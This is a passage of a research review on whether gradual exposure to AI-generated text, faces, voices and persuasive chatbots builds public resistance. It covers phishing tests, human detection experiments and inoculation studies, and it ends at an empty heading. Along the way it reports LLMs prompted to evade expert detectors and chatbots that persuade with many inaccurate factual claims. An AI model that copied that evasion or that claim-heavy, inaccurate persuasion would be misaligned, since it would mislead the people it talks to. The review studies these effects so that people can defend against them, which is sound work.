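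Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people suspect AI use when nobody mentions it. In November 2024 they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a job as a nanny. ChatGPT drafted all the emails. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email without AI, another that a chatbot had written it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about how it was written. Everyone then rated Alex on traits such as sincerity and diligence.

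People who knew a chatbot had written Alex's email rated Alex much lower, by 1.69 standard deviations, than people who believed Alex had written it. Those who were told nothing about AI gave almost the same ratings as those who believed Alex had written it, and the difference of 0.07 was not significant. Yet 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message within the previous two weeks.

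Merely mentioning AI made people more critical. People told that the email could have been written by a person or by AI rated Alex 0.51 standard deviations lower than people told nothing about who wrote it. Even so, Zhu and Molnar calculate from the ratings that the people told about AI put the chance of AI authorship at only about 19%.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment seven months later with 654 new people and different messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. The public had had more time to get used to AI writing, but participants who were told nothing about AI were still no more suspicious.

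Heavy users of AI weren't more suspicious either, which surprised Molnar. He writes in The Conversation that people who used generative AI at least every other day formed essentially the same impressions of an unlabelled message as people who never used it. Other evidence suggests that people who often write with LLMs can be very good at recognising LLM text when asked, so they may be able to spot it but not routinely check for it.

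The experiments probably make people look more trusting than they are. Survey participants have little reason to question who wrote an email from the imaginary Alex. A thank-you note isn't an attack, either, and most people would be embarrassed to accuse a friend of faking one. They might be more careful with a request for money. Molnar told Dolan that his team is now testing whether high stakes or a bad personal experience makes people suspicious.

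Zhu and Molnar suggest, as an explanation, that most people may never have received a convincing message and then found out that AI had written it. They cite a 2018 experiment in which people learned how far to trust a phishing detector only when they used it and got feedback, not when they read a description of it. If the same applies to AI messages, the public could receive thousands of them without learning anything.

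### Fake emails at work

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. For years, many organisations have sent their staff harmless imitations to see who clicks, which is close to a field test of exposure. Staff may know that such tests happen but not which emails are tests, so the results measure what people do unprompted during a working day.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in 2023. Over eight months, each employee received about one fake phishing email a month, from a set of ten. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either plain or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. In the fifth, anyone who clicked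 saw only an error message, so this group kept receiving fake emails without training.

On average, the click rate in the four trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the group without a lesson. The choice of email made a much bigger difference: only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer who saw the click rate fall over a year could easily conclude that staff had become harder to fool when the emails had only become easier to spot. Claims that the public is getting better at spotting AI could be wrong for the same reason.

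The lessons may have done so little because people barely looked at them. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. This difference may reflect the kind of person who finishes lessons, although people who finished the plain pages showed no such advantage.

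The study doesn't directly measure the effect of exposure, because every group received the fake emails, but the totals are not encouraging. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. On average, about 13% of recipients clicked on each email. By a rough calculation, if everyone had been equally likely to click each time and nobody had learned anything, about 64% would have clicked at least once and 24% at least twice. The actual figures were 56% and 26%. Some people are more easily fooled than others, which could hide some learning, but it doesn't look as if one mistake taught most people to be careful.

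An earlier study found that a lesson could even do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. Half the employees saw a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That group clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), while the group without the training page clicked on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks).

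The difference is small but statistically significant, and it may come from a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people answered the questionnaire, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Warnings worked much better. Lain and colleagues put a warning that the email "looks suspicious" at the top of some of the fakes, and clicks fell by about two thirds. A longer warning that listed the reasons was not significantly better than the short one. Many employees could evidently avoid the fakes once they were prompted to look. However, the company didn't put the warning on any genuine emails, so employees may only have been obeying it.

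In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and some of the same colleagues later found a small benefit from training. But Ho and colleagues point out that people who received the training did no better than those who only received emails warning about the consequences of failing future tests. The training may therefore have worked mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. Interviews with 25 employees also revealed misunderstandings and overconfidence.

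Such benefits may not last long. Ho and colleagues cite 2020 research by Reinheimer and others in which people identified phishing better just after a security course but were no better than before a few months later. In Ho and colleagues' own data, employees who had taken their compulsory annual course within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier.

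Early exposure may protect a group even if only some of its members learn from it. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and people kept using it for the whole 15 months. They estimate that if a real attack reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, the first probably within five minutes. The company could then block the email for everyone else. This protection depends on having a reporting button and a department that reads the reports, and a family that receives a call in a cloned voice has neither.

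### How far phishing resembles synthetic media

Phishing tests don't start with weak fakes and work up to strong ones. Both research teams varied the order of the emails, so the results don't show whether starting with weak ones would help. People can also check an email's sender address and link, whereas on a phone call they may have only the sound of the voice to go on. Nobody loses money in a test, and a real loss might teach people more than an error page does.

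The click rates also can't separate better judgement from added suspicion, because they don't count the genuine emails that people reject. Lain and colleagues have some data on such rejections. Staff reported 7,191 emails that weren't part of the tests, and 3,531 of them were harmless.

In some ways, these employees had more help than the public gets from a gradual release of AI models. Many knew that their employer sent fake emails. At UC San Diego Health, even the employees who saw only an error page had to take a security course every year. The 1.7-point improvement also came from lessons given immediately after a mistake, when people had the most reason to pay attention.

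On the other hand, the employees weren't new to phishing. Real phishing emails had been reaching people for two decades, and most employees had presumably learned to ignore the crudest ones long before the tests began. A few more fakes may teach people little, even if the first ones taught them a lot. Nobody knows how often these employees would have clicked without that history. The tests do show that after twenty years of phishing, almost a third of them would still click on a well-chosen email about their holidays.

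## Does skill gained on weaker generators work on stronger ones?

People learn to recognise synthetic media from the output of generators available at the time, and stronger generators may not make the mistakes they learned to look for. The argument for early exposure depends on at least some of their skill carrying over to stronger generators.

The closest thing to a direct test used text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave the same five people five tests, most designed to be harder than the one before. Each test had 60 short non-fiction articles, 30 from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that an LLM had written to match their titles. For each article, people judged whether a person or an LLM had written it, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph explaining why. Nobody told them which answers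 were right.

### Five people and five tests

The research began with five freelancers judging whether articles were written by humans or by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Four of the five rarely or never wrote with LLMs. These four identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also labeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth edited LLM text every day and made almost no mistakes.

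Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. Ten applicants who often used LLMs and had worked as writers or editors judged five articles that had fooled most of the original group. Five passed, and four of them scored at least 90% on the full set. These four and the original top performer became the "experts", who caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones.

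The 92.7% figure overstates the experts' skill because the researchers excluded anyone who scored low. The later tests are fairer because the researchers had already chosen the experts. Frequent LLM use evidently doesn't guarantee the skill, since six of the ten applicants failed despite using LLMs often. One of the four poor performers also used LLMs daily, though not for writing.

The table gives the share of AI articles caught in each test. The averages are calculated from the individual results.

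| Source of the AI articles | Average expert | Majority vote of the five | Annotator 3 | Human articles wrongly flagged by the average expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 100% | 86.7% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 4.0% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 96.7% | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 74.0% | 100% | 0% | 7.3% |

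Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from a different company, Anthropic, and four of the experts had never used Claude. Three of those four caught at least 96.7% of Claude's articles. The fourth, Annotator 2, caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written, so their overall accuracy fell from 98% to 75%. Annotator 2 relied heavily on stock "AI words" and didn't know which ones Claude overused.

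For the third test, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles sentence by sentence, a common way to evade detection software. The experts did as well as before. They mentioned stock AI words in 88% of their explanations of paraphrased articles, up from about 70% for unparaphrased ones, so paraphrasing may have added more of these words.

While the research was under way, OpenAI released o1, a new kind of model that reasons at length before it answers. None of the experts had seen a model like it. Four of them still detected 90% to 100% of the articles by o1-pro, its most capable version, but Annotator 3 detected only five of 30. The group's confidence fell slightly.

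For the last test, the researchers compiled the experts' lists of clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that a reader using it would not detect. Four experts still caught at least 86.7% of these articles, but Annotator 3 caught none. One of the four, Annotator 1, also flagged 23% of the human articles, up from 3% in the first test, so the catch rates alone understate how much the instructions hurt detection.

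Guessing gets 50% right when half of the articles are fake. The average expert beat that by about 45 percentage points on GPT-4o's articles, 38 on o1-pro's and 33 on o1-pro's disguised articles. By this measure, about 85% of the skill transferred to o1-pro, and about 75% to its disguised articles.

These are the best figures for transfer in text, but they describe only five people, who gained their skill by working with LLM text for a living and not from casual exposure. The models all date from 2024 and are now old. The four poor performers didn't take the later tests, so we don't know how an inexperienced reader would have done on o1-pro. The majority vote missed only one AI article in 150, but someone who answers a call from a cloned voice has to judge it alone.

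### Why Annotator 3 failed

In the o1-pro test, Annotator 3 treated informality as a sign of a human writer, citing contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" in two thirds of their explanations. But o1-pro used these freely. Annotator 3 hadn't mentioned formality in the two previous tests. Perhaps the usual clues were missing, and Annotator 3 fell back on a rule about older models that they had never needed to check.

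The other experts relied on different clues. Annotator 1 noticed names, since an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. This clue was no longer useful with o1-pro, which tended to use the names of real people, but Annotator 1 had other clues and still caught 96.7% of its articles. Annotator 4 looked at how specific the details were and why anyone would have written the article. Annotator 5 asked whether the quotations sounded like speech. Both did about as well on o1-pro as on GPT-4o.

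### Adding up the cues

A simple model from signal detection theory shows how much depends on having several cues. Let *dᵢ* be the discrimination (*d′*) that a person would achieve with cue *i* alone. If the cues are independent, so that a misleading impression from one says nothing about the others, a person who weighs them as well as possible achieves

*d′* = √(Σ*dᵢ*²).

A judge who uses four cues, each with a *d′* of 0.8, has a combined *d′* of √(4 × 0.64) = 1.6. When half the items are fake and the judge has no bias, accuracy is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *d′*/2 standard deviations above the mean, which is 79% here. Suppose a new generator then removes three of the cues.

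| What the judge relies on | *d′* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four cues, old generator | 1.6 | 79% |
| Only the surviving cue, new generator | 0.8 | 66% |
| All four cues with the same weights as before, new generator | 0.4 | 58% |
| Only a cue that the new generator removed | 0 | 50% |
| Only a cue that now points the wrong way | −0.8 | 34% |

People keep a useful part of the skill if they know which of the four cues still works. Otherwise they keep checking all four, and the three that no longer work add noise. The last row is roughly what happened to Annotator 3.

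The model probably overestimates how well the judge will do. Flaws often share a cause, so one improvement to a generator may remove several at once. But a new generator can also introduce new flaws.

### Which flaws survive

Both things have happened with faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the visible flaws in 100 faces from each of five generators. Three of them, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network makes images and another is trained to detect them. The other two are Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is a diffusion model, and OpenAI's image generator in ChatGPT with GPT-5. In the table, "high" means a flaw appeared in more than half of the faces, "medium" in 20% to 50%, and "low" in less than 20%. For earrings and glasses, the percentages count only faces that had them.

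| | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | GRAM-HD (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched earrings | High | High | High | Medium | None |
| Lopsided glasses | High | High | High | None | None |
| Malformed teeth | Low | Medium | Medium | None | None |
| Odd skin patterns | Low | High | High | High | None |
| Hair merging into skin | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
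| Oversimplified background | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Too perfect a style | None | None | None | High | High |
| Accuracy of untrained people | 57% | 65% | 72% | 89% | 78% |

Guo and colleagues found 13 kinds of flaw in StyleGAN2's faces, but only two of them appeared in GPT-5's. Someone who learned in 2020 to look for flaws in earrings and glasses would not have found any in GPT-5's faces five years later.

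Yet untrained people did better on GPT-5's faces than on StyleGAN2's, probably because the newer images have a polished look that people can notice without training. The choice of real photographs may also have made GPT-5's faces easier to spot. They all came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection StyleGAN2 was trained on, so StyleGAN2 had learned to imitate the photographs in the test, while GPT-5 worked from written prompts. A scammer who asked GPT-5 for a badly lit snapshot might get a more convincing face.

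People could download nearly undetectable StyleGAN2 faces years before they had the glossier ones made by chatbots, which most people can spot. This order doesn't seem to fit neatly with the defence of gradual release, which assumes that people meet easy fakes before harder ones.

### A lesson on every generator, or on one

Guo and colleagues also trained 524 people. Each person was tested on faces from only one generator, before and after a lesson. About half got a lesson on the flaws of all five generators, and the rest got a lesson on the flaws of just the generator they were tested on.

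For GPT-5, the matched lesson raised accuracy on single images from 82% to 94%, while the mixed lesson barely changed it, from 75% to 76%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the matched lesson raised accuracy from 89% to 97%, but the mixed lesson lowered it from 88% to 81% because people judged more of the real photographs to be fake.

The mixed lesson did cover GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion, but Guo and colleagues think that the variety of flaws overloaded people. The lesson may also have led them to look for flaws that these generators don't produce. People who pick up tips from years of different fakes are in a similar position if nobody tells them which tips no longer work. The mixed lesson did help with StyleGAN2, and for the three GANs the matched lesson's advantage in improvement was not statistically significant.

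This experiment doesn't test transfer directly, since everyone's lesson included the generator they were tested on. A direct test would, for example, train people on StyleGAN3 and then show them faces from GPT-5.

The skill seemed to last. Five months later, 342 of the participants retook the second test, and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. Most inoculation experiments find much more decay. But a third of the participants had dropped out, the images were the same, and everyone had practised on a test right after the lesson. There was also no untrained group for comparison. If the result holds up, people may still remember how to spot a generator's faces after the generator has fallen out of use.

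### From easy fakes to hard ones

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing transfer. The synthetic faces in their lessons all came from StyleGAN3, but half of those in their tests came from StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 is older, but its faces were harder to detect here because they had no obvious flaws. Over the whole experiment, people detected 78% of the StyleGAN3 faces and only 51% of the StyleGAN2 faces. Chen and colleagues concluded that the skill had not carried over properly.

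The averages look more encouraging when real faces are counted too. Before any lesson, people called about 36% of the StyleGAN2 faces fake, and also 36% of the real ones, so they couldn't tell them apart. After one lesson, the figures were about 59% and 41%, a *d′* of roughly 0.45. For StyleGAN3, *d′* rose from about 0.8 to 1.2. The similar gains suggest that most of what people learned from the easier StyleGAN3 faces transferred to the harder StyleGAN2 ones, though they were still wrong about four times in ten on the StyleGAN2 test.

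Everyone in that experiment had some kind of lesson, so practice could explain part of the gain. But in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a control group that took a coffee break instead of a lesson improved only from 68.1% to 68.3%.

The trained group in that study learned about flaws in both GAN and diffusion faces. After the lesson, the share of GAN faces they caught rose from 25% to 63%, and the share of diffusion faces rose from 89% to 95%. But the share of real faces they wrongly rejected also rose, from 22% to 37%. By a rough calculation, their *d′* rose from 0.1 to 0.7 for GAN faces and stayed at about 2.0 for diffusion faces. These figures are shaky because each half of the test had only four faces of each kind, but they show how a lesson can appear to work on a second type of generator when it has only made people readier to say "fake".

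The survey *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which people could no longer judge faces from the newer GANs of the time, and simply having seen similar fakes before did not change their accuracy.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 LLM researchers and practitioners tried to tell human text from AI text across nine languages and several models, and were right 87.6% of the time on average. One of them judged Italian news by three models and scored 88% on a small model adapted to Italian but 100% on the much more powerful GPT-4o, perhaps because the small model wrote more natural Italian. Most of these judgements were easier than those in daily life, because participants saw a human text and an AI text side by side and had to say which was which. When Arabic tweets were shown one at a time, accuracy was 50%, no better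 than guessing.

Detection software also has difficulty with unfamiliar generators. The *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* reports that detection programs are almost perfect on generators they were trained on and between 70% and 100% accurate on others. In tests by Russell and colleagues, the free program Binoculars, on its strict setting, caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles but only 10% of o1-pro's. Four of the five human experts handled the switch to o1-pro far better, presumably because they could use more kinds of evidence.

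### Checks that don't depend on the fake

Mangled hands and stock words are surface flaws that a developer can fix or a user can prompt away. Differences in content are harder to remove, but they aren't reliable cues either. Wang and colleagues found that human writing tended to be more concrete, with more exact names, dates and places, and to have more cultural nuance. Explaining such differences to the models in a prompt fully or partly closed the gap in more than half of cases, though cultural nuance and variety remained difficult for them.

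Some researchers hope that people will still be able to judge faces by overall impression once generators stop making particular flaws. Dawel, whose training directs people to the whole face, says in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that people can spot the most advanced AI faces by what is "too right". Guo and colleagues' participants may have noticed something similar in the idealised style of GPT-5's faces. But Guo and colleagues found that style in none of their StyleGAN faces, the kind Dawel's team used for training, so it may be a different quality from the one Dawel describes. Gray and colleagues reasoned that if super-recognisers succeed by spotting flaws, a lesson on flaws should help them less than it helps other people. The lesson helped both groups about equally, so super-recognisers probably use some other cue, which might or might not survive a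 change of generator.

Checking the source avoids this problem. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, a social media account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped the trains and inspected the bridge. The inspection would have exposed the hoax however realistic the picture was, but Kamali and colleagues report that the hoax delayed 32 trains. Ringing a relative back has the same advantage and is much easier.

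Asking whether a message is plausible is a weaker check. It doesn't depend on image quality, and it can stop someone from believing that a careful uncle suddenly wants £5,000 in gift cards. But it fails when the scammer has a good story, and people may reject true news that sounds strange.

Teaching people to check sources is also harder than it sounds. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation by Guess and others of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell true news from false by 26.5%, but the benefit faded, and the tips did not help people who used little social media. Kamali and colleagues also cite 2024 research by Aslett and others, which found that searching online about a false story could make people believe it more, perhaps because such searches tend to bring up pages that repeat the claim. Calling a known number is safer because it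 reaches a particular person, who knows whether they made the original call.

Weak fakes give people little reason to adopt checks such as calling back to confirm who was speaking, because someone who catches a cloned voice by its metallic sound learns that listening works.

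## Does resistance carry over to other topics and to persuasion by chatbots?

A person who has learned to distrust cloned voices may later encounter a misleading article about vaccines, or a chatbot that argues for a policy without faking anything. Early exposure prepares people for these only if their resistance carries over to arguments, topics and media that the exposure didn't cover.

### From one argument to another

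The narrowest kind of transfer is to a new objection against the same belief. In McGuire's one-session experiment, refutations alone protected students well against the objections they covered but hardly at all against others, which would make *t*, the fraction of the gain that transfers, about 0.01. For students who also read supportive essays, *t* was about 0.8.

Two earlier experiments that McGuire describes had much better results with two days or a week between the refutation and the attack, which may have given students time to think of their own reasons. The refutations gave substantial protection against objections they had not mentioned, though less than against the ones they had. Researchers later pooled 54 cases and found that refuting objections different from those in the attack protected people about as well as refuting the same ones, so the failure in the one-session experiment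 looks like the exception.

All of this transfer took place within a single belief, however. Students who had learned to defend yearly check-ups were still defending yearly check-ups.

### From one topic to another

In a study of 120 college students, *Inoculation’s efficacy with young adults’ risky behaviors*, Parker, Ivanov and Compton (2012) found that inoculating students against pressure to have unprotected sex also protected their attitudes to binge drinking, which the treatment had not covered. The two topics are closely related, since students often take both risks on the same evening and wanting to stay in control is a reason to avoid both. In a 2016 follow-up with 118 people, some read an inoculation message on one topic, and the researchers then attacked everyone's attitudes to three related topics. The inoculated people argued back more and changed their minds less, though the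 researchers claimed only "some evidence" of wider protection.

Linked attitudes can't explain transfer between unrelated subjects, which requires people to recognise the same trick in a new place. Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, describe an experiment in which Cook and colleagues explained how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The explanation protected people against fake experts on climate change. But the same lesson also warned that some critics question the scientific consensus on climate for political reasons, so it wasn't entirely about a different topic.

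Lewandowsky and Yesilada showed 591 people in Britain a five-minute video, either about bitcoin and the origin of money or about three misleading techniques: hasty generalisation, emotional language and setting groups against each other. The techniques video used generic political examples and didn't mention Islam. Everyone then watched either an Islamophobic or a radical-Islamist video, which the researchers had made to resemble extremist material on YouTube.

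The lesson helped about equally against both. On five-point scales, people who had seen it rated the extremist video's reliability at 1.95, compared with 2.30 for those who hadn't (a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations), and their likelihood of sharing it at 1.44, compared with 1.64 (about 0.2). They also agreed with the video slightly less (about 0.2). The lesson made no difference to what people chose to watch next from a list of titles that ran from harmless to extreme. The researchers suspect that participants didn't see the titles as increasingly extreme.

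This experiment tested people on a new topic but not on new techniques. The researchers wrote both extremist scripts around the three techniques taught in the lesson, and people watched the videos minutes after the lesson. A video that used a different technique would have been a harder test. Nobody watched an honest video, so some of the effect may be general suspicion. Lewandowsky and Yesilada think this is unlikely because an earlier study found that inoculation improves people's ability to tell true from false, but critics of *Bad News* dispute that claim.

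By this standard, a lesson on cloned voices is very different from a lesson on chatbots. A cloned voice impersonates someone, whereas a chatbot can mislead people without impersonating anyone, by presenting facts selectively. Nobody seems to have taught people about fake voices or images and then tested whether they were better at resisting a persuasive chatbot.

### Recognising AI without resisting it

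*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI text would persuade people less if they could always recognise it. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

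The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label didn't detectably reduce persuasion. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The label could have had a small protective effect, but the data rule out one large enough to remove a fifth of the persuasion. People with more experience of AI responded to the label much as everyone else did.

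The readers weren't necessarily gullible. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and corrected any factual errors in the messages by hand. The label identified the author, which doesn't affect whether an argument is sound and gave readers no reason to think the message was misleading.

Older research is more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages they thought an AI had written. In a third, people thought less of the AI's competence but were just as willing to use its advice. It seems that people can rate a message lower because of its source and still be influenced by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured influence directly, so their result is more relevant here.

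### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Recognition should matter more with a fake video, because a confession that never happened is not evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people. In two, a fictional local official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Before the video, some viewers read a specific warning that it was a deepfake, and in the second experiment others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

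The table gives the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason. Some viewers saw a real recording of the same script, with the same warnings.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
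| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

A comparison group saw the official's video with noise covering the incriminating words, and only 10.4% thought he was guilty because of the video.

Some viewers didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the result. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. These 28 were judging an invented man in an invented story, and may have assumed that the experimenters had included the confession for a reason. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out explanations like this.

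Recognition did help, and the second experiment gives some idea of how much. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), people averaged 2.14 after watching the deepfake without a warning and −0.29 after watching the version with the noise. Those who had read either warning and knew the video was fake averaged 0.43. The deepfake therefore moved unwarned viewers by 2.43 points, and those who knew it was fake by about 70% less. If the same held for other deepfakes, a course that enabled an extra 12% of the public to recognise them would reduce their average influence by about 8%. Even that may be too high, since people who accept a warning are probably harder to convince in general. For the AI-written policy messages, where knowing that AI wrote them made almost no difference, the reduction would be close to zero.

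*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. A deepfake "witness" on a podcast named a fictional politician as the driver in a hit-and-run. A specific warning lowered belief in his guilt, but people who read it still thought him guiltier than people who read about the crash and saw no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard a voiceover that introduced the witness as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. The warning and the voiceover together removed only about half of the video's influence. The researchers suggest that people dislike an unexplained event, so they keep believing the accusation when they have no better explanation.

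In their first experiment, British viewers found the version where the witness spoke with an Indian accent more reliable and were less likely to think it a deepfake. The researchers had expected the accent to make viewers trust her less. They suspect that people notice the flaws in artificial speech more easily in an accent they know well. If so, the ability to detect cloned voices may not even transfer from one accent to another.

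The influence of a known fake may be short-lived. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes research in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Media literacy warnings had almost no effect, but most of the bad feeling had gone by the end of the week. Repeating the false claims did not make them more believable, which is some reassurance about the illusory truth effect.

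### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A text conversation has no face, voice or background in which a flaw could appear. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, investigated what makes conversational AI persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 LLMs instructed to argue for a particular position on a political issue. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

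Chatbots persuade partly through conversation itself. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) more by talking to people than by showing them a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. About the same fraction of the climate text's protection remained after a month, so there is no obvious reason to expect inoculation to outlast the persuasion it is meant to prevent.

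The table shows how much further opinions moved when the researchers changed something about the chatbot.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Open models with a second model choosing the most persuasive of several replies | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
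| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimated from the trend) | 1.59 |
| Information about the person it was talking to | 0.43 |

Most of the changes that made the chatbot more persuasive also led it to make more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Some techniques from political campaigning, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

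The extra claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one told to provide facts.

Visual flaws are irrelevant here, and the stylistic signs of AI writing help little more. The experts in Russell and colleagues' experiment could probably have told from the style that a machine was writing, but not which of its 25 claims were false. They would have had to check the claims, and nine minutes is too short to check many.

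Weak and strong chatbots both persuade by piling up facts, which could help the exposure argument. Someone who learned to distrust a flood of statistics from a poor model could apply that lesson to a better one, unlike someone who learned to look for mismatched earrings. But the public can't see when chatbots become more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o had the same name and, as far as outsiders can tell, the same size, yet the later one was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

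Those models are now old. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues described the leading models as about as persuasive as humans, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's minds in text conversations. The main limit on AI persuasion may now be attention, since people who discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes in a paid survey may not do so at home.

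### A warning about motives

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning does protect people in such conversations. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an LLM tried to change people's minds about political topics, such as housing policy. Some participants first read a warning, in fewer than 60 words, that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

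The warning cut attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was 1.8 points out of 100 in one experiment and a little over 3 in the other. Also telling people in advance which side the LLM would take made no significant further difference. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant either.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. The LLM usually argued against people's initial position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. Some of the movement that Orchinik and Rand measured is probably this drift, which no warning can prevent. On the other hand, people who have just read that a chatbot may manipulate them may not like to admit that it changed their minds, which would make the reduction look larger than it is.

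This warning may have worked where the AI label failed because it alerted people to a motive, while the label only identified the author. Orchinik and Rand based the warning on the theory that people resist once they realise someone is trying to persuade them. It is closer to the forewarning in the 1961 experiment than to full inoculation, because it contains no refutation. The comparison with the label is only suggestive, because a conversation and a single message differ in many other ways.

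This result supports the early exposure argument less than the 48% might suggest. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so it's unknown whether it would still help a week later, let alone when the next generation of models arrives. The experiments also didn't test whether the warning works as well against stronger models as against weaker ones. One used GPT-4.1 and the other used Grok 4.5, but the topics and questions differed too, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of the model.

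The size of the effect may even count against the idea that exposure builds resistance. By 2026, Americans had had years to discover that chatbots can be one-sided. If ordinary use had taught them this and they had kept it in mind, a short paragraph could hardly have halved the persuasion. Perhaps they did know it and needed only a reminder. In that case, exposure would still not have met the sixth condition of the exposure argument, which is that people apply the lesson without a prompt.

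### Playing the part of an LLM

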